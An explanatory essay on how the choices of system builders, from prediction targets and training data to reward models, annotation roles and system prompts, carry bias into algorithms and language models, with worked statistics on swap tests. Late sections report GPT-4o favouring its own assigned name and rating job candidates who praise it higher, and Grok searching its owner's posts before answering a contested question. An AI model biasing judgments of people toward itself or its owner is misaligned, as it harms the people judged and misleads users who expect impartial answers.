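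That is a real argument for mixed teams, but it doesn't depend on women writing fairer code. If a man's program and a woman's program both score female candidates 5 points too low, the average of their scores will also be 5 points too low. This distinction is easy to miss. VentureBeat corrected its headline and article for misinterpreting the paper, and the article's web address still contains the words "white men are the worst at reducing ai bias".

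### What the engineers could not choose

The researchers had already decided what the programs should predict, which data the engineers would get and how to judge success. The target, a score on a standardised test, was very clear. The engineers earned grades or bonuses for accurate predictions about a representative group of people, so even an engineer who thought women were bad at maths had a reason to keep that opinion out of the program.

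Many real projects lack these safeguards. An employer who wants to predict who will be a "good employee" has to choose a stand-in, such as a manager's rating or how long people stay, and may never learn how the rejected applicants would have done. Prejudice can more easily affect the result of such a project. The experiment tested whether programmers' prejudice affects a program when there is a right answer and a reward for finding it. It couldn't test whether prejudice affects the choice of task or target.

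For the same reason, the experiment doesn't refute a common argument for diverse teams. Kusner and Loftus write in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020) that the shortage of women and minorities in statistics and machine learning "directly contributes to the creation of unfair algorithms". Their example is face detection software that works poorly on black faces, probably because its developers trained it largely on pictures of white people. The developers' important decision there was which pictures to use, and Cowgill's engineers had no such decision to make.

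The later puzzle study had too different a subject to count as a replication. Johansen and colleagues named the engineers' experiment as the most relevant earlier work and called for more studies of programmers. Cowgill's CV (2026) lists the experiment as a 2020 conference paper. The experiment is worth repeating with the engineers choosing the target themselves.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

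A case from American health care shows how much the choice of target can matter. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health organisations applied such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had records for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They could also see the system's inputs and target, which outsiders rarely can.

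The system gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The inputs came from insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital wanted to know who needed care most, but the system was trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

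The system predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A system that predicted costs correctly would therefore tend to give a black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient. Black patients were also sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, against 3.8 for white patients.

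Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in spending. Poor patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance. Black patients also trust the health system less on average, and some doctors may treat them differently. So if prejudice entered the scores, it may well have come from people who worked in clinics and never saw the software.

To estimate how much the gap mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A working system would probably achieve less, because it would have to predict patients' illnesses, whereas the simulation used their actual illnesses.

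A second test was closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
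| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of black patients in the selected group. The new group accounted for a smaller share of spending and a larger share of illness, which presumably suits a programme for people with complex health needs. Since the researchers held everything else constant, the target alone produced the change. This is strong evidence that builders' choices can change whom a system favours.

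The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were black. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had used the new health model to choose the sickest people within each band.

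None of this shows that the developers were prejudiced against black patients. They had ordinary reasons to predict costs, since one aim of the programme was to save money and insurers already had detailed records of spending. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar targets, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. The developers built into the system the priority of saving money and the assumption that people who need more care receive more of it.

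That assumption comes more easily to someone who has never had trouble seeing a doctor. A developer whose family had put off treatment because the clinic was two bus rides away might have questioned it. This seems a better argument for diverse teams than the hope that women or minorities will write less biased code once someone else has set the target. But it is a guess, because Obermeyer and colleagues did not study who built the system, and Cowgill's engineers had no influence over the target.

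### Leanings that come from captions

Builders of image models often train them on more captioned pictures from the web than anyone could check by hand. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely such models follow their data. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. Developers have used it to train versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from descriptions and was trained on parts of a larger collection from the same source.

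The team used software to find nearly 200 million people in the images and label their apparent gender. It labelled about 42 per cent as men, 35 per cent as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the team took the images that had the word in the caption and showed only men or only women. They measured the data's leaning for that word by the share of these images that showed women.

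They measured the models' leanings separately. For CLIP, they compared how strongly the model associated each word with pictures of women and of men. For Stable Diffusion, they used a prompt such as "a picture of a sailor" for each word, aimed to collect 100 usable images per word, and counted how many showed a woman.

A straight line fitted to the gender bias in the data accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation between words in the models' gender bias (R²). When captions containing a word appear mostly beside men, or mostly beside women, the models usually lean the same way. This does not mean that the data caused 60 to 70 per cent of all stereotyped pictures, or that programmers caused the rest. The researchers think the remaining variation comes from indirect links between words, more complicated patterns in the data and amplification during training. Fitting curves instead of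 straight lines improved the prediction by only one to three percentage points.

R² would also miss some kinds of bias. Suppose a developer's decision made Stable Diffusion draw men 10 percentage points more often for every word. The whole line would move down, but the points would fit it equally well, so R² would stay the same. A high R² therefore shows that the differences between words largely follow the data, but it doesn't rule out bias added by the builders. The researchers also didn't retrain the models on altered data, so the link is a correlation, although it would be surprising if the captions had no causal role. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant images showed people who were not white.

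Most of the people who wrote the captions and uploaded the photographs had no part in building either model, but developers chose to use their work. LAION's compilers kept only web images that matched their captions and removed duplicates, and they could have filtered for other things. A developer who uses such a collection may pass on the prejudices of millions of people without sharing them.

### Where the argument is weakest

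The evidence supports the claims that builders hold biases, that they have choices to make and that some of those choices change whom a system favours. Support is weaker for the claim that their prejudices influence the choices. In the puzzle experiment, people's backgrounds influenced a decision about a letter of the alphabet, but that decision favours nobody. Cowgill and colleagues looked for an effect of gender stereotypes on code and didn't find one, but prejudice had little opportunity to affect the code in that setting. In the hospital case, the decisive choice had a large effect on black patients, but the known motives for it were financial.

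The argument is much stronger when "bias" includes assumptions and priorities. A company that cares mainly about cost is likely to build a system that predicts cost, and the system will then favour people who have cost more in the past. This can happen even if nobody at the company thinks badly of anyone. In prediction software, then, a lopsided result is better evidence about the data and the target than about the programmers' feelings. People's views can enter language models at additional stages, such as when annotators rate answers.

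Johansen and colleagues describe how to test whether programmers' prejudices pass into their programs. Researchers would measure a bias in the programmers, give them a realistic programming task in which it could matter, and then look for the same bias in the finished program. The hospital's problem would suit such an experiment well. Researchers could measure engineers' attitudes to race, give them patients' records, ask them to find the people who most need help, and let them choose the target. They could then compare the scores that each engineer's program gives to equally sick black and white patients.

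## How makers' values reach a language model

The engineers in Cowgill's experiment could influence their programs only by writing them differently. The makers of a language model can influence it in many more ways. They select the text it learns from, or start from another company's model. They hire annotators and tell them what to look for, train the model on the annotators' preferences or on written principles, and often add a system prompt. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe the result as a series of layers, each of which inherits something from the one below. A leaning that enters in an early layer can survive the later ones, and the people who work on the later layers may not know it is there.

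### The choice of text

Developers decide which websites, books and languages go into pretraining and which pages to filter out. Much of the remaining text records what people did and liked, with or without good reasons. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how models respond to such a record when the options are equal.

One experiment gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 a prompt about two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tana. According to the prompt, the currencies belonged to the same country, exchanged one for one and were "objectively equal", but people had been found to prefer, for instance, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. In half of the sessions the names were swapped. The models then chose between a certain payment of 10 units in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with even odds. The two options are worth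 the same.

The researchers counted 37.5 per cent of the sessions as following the reported preference, meaning that the model took the certain payment when it came in the popular currency but not otherwise. The figure was 17 per cent when the certain payment was only 5 units, so that following the preference cost half the money.

Copying other people can be reasonable. As Yechiam and Tarabeih acknowledge, a model may assume there is an unknown reason to prefer one of the currencies. They therefore ran a second version in which people had taken 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who thought the currencies equal would do that, so the choice is no evidence of a preference for Tenits. The models still favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before, and in every session GPT-4o treated the choice as a sign of preference in its written answers.

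Telling a model that a preference is a bias may not help much either. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models abstracts of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. When the abstract reported that people on average give losses 1.96 times the weight of gains, GPT-4o gave them 1.79 times the weight. When the reported average was 1.07, GPT-4o's figure was 1.04. The effect on Qwen was much smaller. Yechiam and Tarabeih also told the models to use only the information provided, which encourages copying.

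All these experiments put the human preference in the prompt, so they don't show that a model picks up preferences in the same way during pretraining. If it does, training data full of reports about employers who prefer men could make the model more likely to choose Mark in a tie, even if every report condemned those employers.

### The choice of base model

Many developers never choose the pretraining text, because they download an existing model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and train it further. Reward models, which score answers during post-training, are usually built from existing language models too.

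Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary. That question has no correct answer, so the scores show which words a reward model favours when none is better on merit. The researchers sorted the words using a psychological word list that distinguishes agency (success, skill, capability) from communion (love, family, friendship).

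The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based model. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just how familiar the words are.

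The ten models came from different developers, who might have used different preference data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In another series of runs, the two came close together after roughly 100,000 pairs, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both. Another team's pair of reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences, although their training method deliberately preserved more of the original model.

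The researchers found the same difference in Llama and Gemma themselves, including the versions that had only been through pretraining, so annotators cannot have been its only source. They didn't identify which texts or training decisions produced it, and nothing in their results suggests that Meta or Google intended it. A developer who picks Llama because it is fast or cheap also gets its leaning towards freedom and success.

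One-word answers are very different from decisions about people, and nobody has shown that a preference for the word "success" would help Anna or Mark. But the experiment does show that two teams can give identical instructions to identical annotators and still end up with reward models with different values.

### What annotators are asked to do

Suppose five annotators compare an answer that recommends Anna with one that recommends Mark, and three of them mark Anna's as better. What the company should do with this result depends on why it asked them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for annotators. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.)

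Under "extension", annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. If the designers think Anna and Mark are tied, the three annotators made a mistake and the company can overrule them. Under "evidence", annotators help establish a fact, such as whether Anna is better qualified or whether most people would think so. A vote of three to two is weak evidence of either. Under "authority", annotators have some right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, as a small legislature does. Anna then wins because she has the majority, and the designers have a reason to accept the result even if they disagree.

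Each annotator role calls for different people and instructions. A company that wants annotators to extend its own judgement should hire people who can reproduce it, ask them which answer best fits company policy, and check their answers against labels written by its staff. A company that wants evidence about job qualifications should hire people who know the job. If annotators are to have authority, they need to be a random or representative sample, and it is better to ask them what the system should be allowed to do than what fits company policy. Disagreement is noise when annotators are extending the company's judgement, but it is to be expected when they represent a divided public.

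The company must also turn the five marks into training data. It can record that Anna's answer is better, or that 60 per cent of annotators thought so. Recording only the majority verdict hides how narrow the split was. According to Coyne, the majority verdict is often appropriate under extension, but a percentage is better for measuring community standards. Under authority, majority rule is a natural starting point, though some philosophers doubt that it is fair.

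The case for extension is that someone has to be answerable for the product, and that designers who can overrule annotators can also remove the annotators' prejudices. But extension lets a few employees settle questions for everyone who uses the model, with no check on any prejudices of their own. The case for authority is that values in a widely used system need to be legitimate as well as sensible. One objection is that annotators work for the company, which writes their instructions and can ignore their judgments. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then don't interfere with them, and that a company could do the same. The company would have to agree to be bound, however, and Coyne finds that companies seldom agree to this explicitly.

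Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and deciding what role annotators should play in each. This seems right for ties. Whether two CVs show the same experience is a matter of evidence, while the public has some claim to be heard on whether an employer should favour the applicant from an underrepresented group. But if most annotators favoured Anna simply because she is a woman, that would not make her sex relevant, even if the annotators were representative of the public.

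### Why equal rewards leave an old leaning in place

When engineers train a language model to earn higher scores from the reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, since otherwise the training can produce strange text that happens to score well. Christian and colleagues give the formula for the model that balances the two aims perfectly. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*,

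*π*<sub>trained</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *π*<sub>base</sub>(*y* | *x*) · exp(*β* · *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*.

Here *π* is the probability of the answer, *r* is its reward, and *β* sets how much the reward counts compared with staying close to the starting model. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one and is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

Now let A be the answer "Anna" and M the answer "Mark". Dividing one probability by the other removes *Z*:

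*π*<sub>trained</sub>(A) / *π*<sub>trained</sub>(M) = [*π*<sub>base</sub>(A) / *π*<sub>base</sub>(M)] · exp(*β* · (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>)).

Taking logarithms gives

trained log-odds = base log-odds + *β* · (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>).

If the reward model gives both applicants the same score, *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub> is zero and the last term disappears, however large *β* is. Training then leaves the odds unchanged, so a leaning of 0.10 towards Anna stays at 0.10, and software that takes the top answer will pick her every time. An impartial reward model therefore doesn't make the language model impartial. To cancel the leaning, the reward model would have to score Mark 0.10/*β* higher than Anna.

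This holds even when training changes the model's behaviour a great deal. Suppose the starting model gives "Anna" a probability of 0.42, "Mark" 0.38 and a suggestion to toss a coin 0.20. The reward model gives the two names equal scores and the coin toss a higher one, so exp(*βr*) is 20 times as large for the coin toss as for either name.

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
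| "Anna" | 42.0% | 8.8% |
| "Mark" | 38.0% | 7.9% |
| Toss a coin | 20.0% | 83.3% |

The model now usually suggests a coin toss. If a user insists on a name, or the software accepts only a name, the odds of Anna over Mark are still 42 to 38.

The reward model may also be biased. It too was built from a language model, so the same leaning can enter the formula twice, through the starting probabilities and through the reward. If *β* is 2 and the reward model scores Anna's answer 0.05 higher, the log-odds double from 0.10 to 0.20, and her probability rises from 0.525 to 0.550.

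The "base" in the formula is the model this stage starts from. That model has often already been trained on example answers, so the earlier leanings include any that came from those answers. Real training only approximates the formula, and the formula doesn't apply to some training methods because they leave out the penalty.

### How a majority in the data grows

The formula describes what happens when rewards are equal, but annotators and example answers often favour one side. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how closely a model follows such an imbalance. They took American survey questions whose majority answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and used them to build eleven sets of training examples. Across the sets, the share of answers matching the first group's majority answer rose from 0 to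 100 per cent in steps of ten.

Three base models, each with about seven or eight billion parameters, went through five training paths. Every path began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. One path stopped there. A second added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a chosen answer more probable relative to a rejected one. A third instead added group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model produces several answers and learns from those that score above the rest. The last two paths used both methods, one in each order.

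The agreement score is the share of the model's answers that match the first group's majority, leaving out answers that match neither group:

agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂).

The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its training examples did. Suppose 70 per cent of the examples match Democrats, and the trained model matches Democrats on 84 questions and Republicans on 16. Its agreement score is 0.84 and its amplification is 0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. Fine-tuning alone produced a similar result for Llama on the party questions, with an average amplification of 13.8 points across the unbalanced mixtures. Adding DPO raised the average to 17.9 points, but adding DPO and then GRPO reduced it to 0.2.

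On questions that the training examples covered in different words, average amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of three models, three pairs of groups and five paths. On other questions, the models still leaned towards the group with more examples, but usually by less than the examples did.

Part of the amplification comes from taking only the model's most probable answer, so an option that is slightly more probable is chosen every time. When Liu and colleagues compared the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on every path, most of all after fine-tuning alone, but some remained. It largely disappeared when they trained the models to write out their reasoning before answering, though the models still leaned in the same direction as the examples.

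Makers can give a model a strong preference between equal options without holding a strong view themselves. If 60 per cent of the training examples happen to favour one kind of applicant, the finished model may favour that kind much more than 60 per cent of the time.

### Undoing a leaning, and passing it on

Liu and colleagues then used a second round of fine-tuning to bring models that already leaned one way back to the middle. This worked for every starting point, from models that almost always sided with Republicans to ones that almost always sided with Democrats. It needed only a roughly balanced set of examples, with 40 to 60 per cent from each side.

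DPO left more of the old leaning in place than fine-tuning did. With a balanced set, models stayed close to where they had started, and the most one-sided ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. DPO aims at the trained model the formula describes, but without building a separate reward model. Balanced examples in effect give both sides the same reward, so the formula suggests that the starting odds survive. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards the mixture in the new examples, without anchoring it to those odds.

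Training paths that included GRPO sometimes failed to bring a model to the middle, whatever the mixture. With DPO followed by GRPO, models never reached the middle from four of the eleven starting points for Llama, five for Qwen, and eight for OLMo, an openly documented model from a research institute. This path had amplified new imbalances the least, so a developer who chose it to avoid adding a leaning could find an inherited one especially hard to remove.

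The first stage of training also affected how easily a prompt could later change a model's answers. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages, those that had leaned that way from the start gave up 14 per cent of their Democratic answers when a prompt ordered them to choose the Republican one. Those that had started neutral gave up 39 per cent. So two models with similar test scores can react differently to the same instruction.

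A leaning can also pass from one model to another. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on a large "teacher" model's answers to questions. Liu and colleagues made pairs of teachers with opposite leanings and had each answer 5,000 questions from a set of school maths problems, a set of exam questions or a set of language puzzles. None of the questions were about the survey topics. The students still differed in the same direction as their teachers for every training path, group, student model and set of questions.

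How a leaning gets into the answers to maths problems remains unclear. But a company's model can inherit values from a model the company did not build, through data that contain no objectionable opinions. Reading the training examples for prejudice would not reveal the problem.

### Written principles and system prompts

Some makers replace part of the annotators' work with written principles. Anthropic, for example, publishes a document about how its model Claude should behave and calls it a constitution. In a method the company described in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers using a written principle, and its choices replace human ratings as training data. In Coyne's terms, this is a very direct form of extension, because the designers state their judgement and software applies it.

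Principles have the advantage that outsiders can read and dispute them, but they still leave room for other influences. A rule against sex discrimination implies that Anna's first name should not count in her favour, but it doesn't determine who should get the job when she and Mark are tied. If the judging model has to pick one answer, its own leanings may determine which one it picks.

A system prompt can change a model's leanings without further training. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) discovered this by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave chatbots the names of two competing models and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and asked them to write one of the names after each word. A score of 50 per cent means no preference. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude with a score of 90 per cent and over Google's Gemini with 98 per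 cent. Gemini and Claude also favoured their own names.

When the researchers sent the same task to GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for programmers, the scores fell to 51 and 53 per cent. The website apparently adds a system prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT, which the other interface doesn't. Adding one line with that information brought the scores back above 90 per cent. When the researchers instead told GPT-4o that it was the competing model, it favoured the competitor almost every time. Its preference between OpenAI and Google also depended on which model it was told it was. Preferences between chief executives were less uniform. GPT-4o favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman even when told it was ChatGPT, though less strongly than when told it was Gemini.

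The label also affected ratings of people. The researchers asked for ratings of a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated the candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale and the one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated the candidate who praised Gemini higher. Across all the tests of this kind, which also covered security software and medical chatbots, the option that matched the assigned identity would win about 66 per cent of the time. The figure was 65 per cent in a smaller set of tests that added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased.

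The models seem to associate good things with whatever identity they are given, and the system prompt sets that identity. A model favors a rival as soon as it is given the rival's name, so the scores from the websites do not reflect trained loyalty to the models' makers. Lehr and colleagues even obtained the effect with "Kingo", a model they had invented, and its fictitious parent company.

Something similar may explain the best-known case of an owner's influence on a chatbot. In July 2025, soon after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that the chatbot sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok's visible log showed that it searched Musk's social network, X, for his posts about the conflict before answering "Israel".

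Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt that Grok disclosed. xAI later said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions of its own, but that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the prompt. The log shows that the owner's views reached the answer directly. But if xAI's account is right, this required no instruction, only a model that could identify itself as xAI's product and use a search tool.

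### Do models share their creators' ideology?

A broader claim is that each model takes on the outlook of the people who made it. The main evidence comes from *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), since published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable its description was, from very negative to very positive. The researchers grouped the figures by what they stood for, such as human rights or nationalisation, and compared the average ratings.

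Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. American models asked in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models asked in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated many Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders higher. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty.

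The contrast between Gemini and Grok fits the public images of the companies that make them, but other results fit less well. Buyl and colleagues found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were closer to Grok than to Gemini, although few people would expect those companies to share Musk's politics. The researchers write that they did not try to identify causes, because most makers disclose too little about how they build their models. The differences that the paper's title attributes to "creators" may therefore be effects of national data, language or law.

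Language matters, since the same model gave different ratings in different languages. It can't explain everything, because models from different regions also differed overall. But Chinese companies probably train their models on more Chinese text than American companies do, and a model may carry what it learned from that text into its English answers. Researchers need to test the same model before and after post-training to separate the effects of the training text from those of the company's later decisions.

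Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven pairs of models from seven companies. They wrote short scenarios about two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the roles and the order of the countries, so a consistent preference for China could not come from the facts of the case or from its place in the list. The table gives the average log-odds in favour of China for the four Chinese companies when the questions were in English:

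| Company and model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1. Models from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral all moved against China. Post-training moved the model towards its maker's side in six of the seven pairs, with Yi the exception. If the direction of each shift were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a probability of about 3 per cent.

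The leaning extended even to invented countries, with Qwen favouring "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and disfavouring "Bretherland", which sounds English. Qwen could not have learned anything about their conduct from text, so the sound of the name must have acted as a proxy, much as a first name does for an applicant's sex. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its preference for China from 3.09 to 1.37 on one form of the question, which still means odds of almost 4 to 1.

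Bladon and Bent conclude that the preferences come from post-training rather than the pretraining text. Christian and colleagues traced a difference in values to pretraining. The two findings concern different values, so they can both be right, but the first is open to doubt because base models are hard to test with questions. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, base models picked the first option listed at least 95 per cent of the time, and the researchers declined to infer any values from those answers. Bladon and Bent average over both orders, which cancels the effect of option order. But if a base model hardly responds to the content of a multiple-choice question, it will look neutral whatever associations it has learned. Post-training might create a preference, or it might teach the model to answer in a way that reveals one. Post-training also uses data, so "the humans, not the data"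 is an oversimplification.

Even if post-training is the source, the company might have aimed for a pro-Chinese model, or the leaning might be a side effect of training for helpfulness with Chinese annotators and examples. Bladon and Bent can't tell which. Chinese law is another possible cause. Since August 2023, it has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a company may train its model to follow the state's position whatever its staff believe. Yet all four Chinese companies worked under the same government, and only Alibaba's model clearly favoured China.

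Results for a company's model can also depend on the test. Buyl and colleagues described Alibaba's model as more internationally minded than Baidu's when both answered in Chinese. Bladon and Bent didn't test Baidu's model, but in their scenarios a smaller version of Alibaba's had by far the strongest preference for China. Mistral's model disfavoured France when asked in English and favoured it when asked in French, but this comparison is shaky because in English the model gave only 9 per cent of its probability to the two permitted answers.

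The evidence shows that models from different places and companies have different leanings, and that some of these appear or grow during post-training, which the makers control. It doesn't show that most of the leanings are the makers' own opinions. Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, says in an interview for Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". That may be true of a description of a politician, where somebody has to decide which facts to mention. But for two tied applicants, neutrality can be defined simply as giving each the same chance of being picked.

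## How unequal treatment of equals is measured

If neutrality between two tied applicants means giving each the same chance, a single decision can't show that a system isn't neutral, because a fair coin would also give Anna the job half the time. Researchers therefore present the same case many times, change only the protected attribute or a proxy for it, and compare the results. Cowgill's team ran this paired swap test on the engineers' programs. The method grew out of experiments on human employers.

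### Résumés sent to human employers

British researchers were sending invented job applications to employers by 1970. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 made-up résumés. Most employers received four, two stronger and two weaker. The researchers randomly chose one of each pair to carry a name typical of black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. The others carried names typical of white Americans, such as Emily Walsh. The researchers took the first names from birth records and asked people in Chicago what race each one suggested. They dropped names such as Jerome, which is much more common among black Americans but which many people did not recognise as a typically black name.

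Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Since the names were assigned at random, the quality of the résumés can't explain the gap. But the gap was wider among the stronger résumés (4.1 percentage points) than among the weaker ones (2.3), so an experiment with only weak résumés would have found less discrimination.

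The experiment reveals little about any one employer. An employer who called only Emily might have liked her résumé better, since the four résumés differed in content. The researchers could hardly send an employer the same résumé under two names. But a language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so a researcher can show it Anna's CV and then ask again with Mark's name on the same CV.

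### The steps of a swap test

A test on a model that picks between two applicants usually goes like this:

1. Fix the relevant content, such as the job description and the two CVs.
2. Exchange the names, or the stated sex or race, so that each CV appears once as the woman's and once as the man's.
3. Exchange the order, so that each group comes first equally often.
4. Repeat this with many CVs, names and wordings.
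5. Compare how often the model picks each group.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons.

A test for gender bias can use CVs of unequal quality if it shows each pair twice and swaps the names the second time. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, did this with 22 models, using pairs of different CVs for the same profession. Each CV appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's, so a model that judged only the content would have picked women and men equally often.

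Repetition matters partly because some models give different answers to the same question. Havinga sent each of 9,450 requests to TypeSafe's model twice, and its top answer changed for 135 of them. If a few answers change when names are swapped, that is therefore not evidence of bias in that model unless most of the changes go in the same direction.

The last step is to correct for the number of comparisons, because the more there are, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage. With 36 independent comparisons and no bias anywhere, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 84 per cent. They used the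 Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. Havinga used Holm's method, which is stricter and limits the chance of even one false finding. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, the models rated black applicants 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.002 to 0.092. That difference would have been significant as a single test, but it was not significant after the correction.

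### 560 women and 440 men

Suppose a researcher has 250 pairs of CVs, with a woman's name on one CV in each pair and a man's name on the other. The researcher shows a model four versions of each pair, covering both ways of assigning the names and both orders of the CVs. In the resulting 1,000 choices, the model picks the woman 560 times and the man 440 times.

The simplest measure is the difference, 56 − 44 = 12 percentage points. If the choices were independent, a model with no preference would produce a split this uneven less than twice in 10,000 tests. (They are not quite independent, because four of them concern the same two CVs, so a careful analyst would calculate the uncertainty pair by pair.)

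Statistical significance depends heavily on the number of choices, so researchers also report an effect size, which doesn't. For two proportions a common one is Cohen's *h*:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

With *p*₁ = 0.56 and *p*₂ = 0.44, *h* is 1.691 − 1.451 = 0.24. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The formula stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so a gap between 1 and 3 per cent gives a larger *h* than a gap between 50 and 52 per cent. The value also depends on which shares are compared. The models Rozado tested picked women 56.9 per cent of the time, and the paper reports an *h* of 0.28 between the women's share and the men's. Comparing the women's share with the 50 per cent expected from a neutral model gives 0.14.

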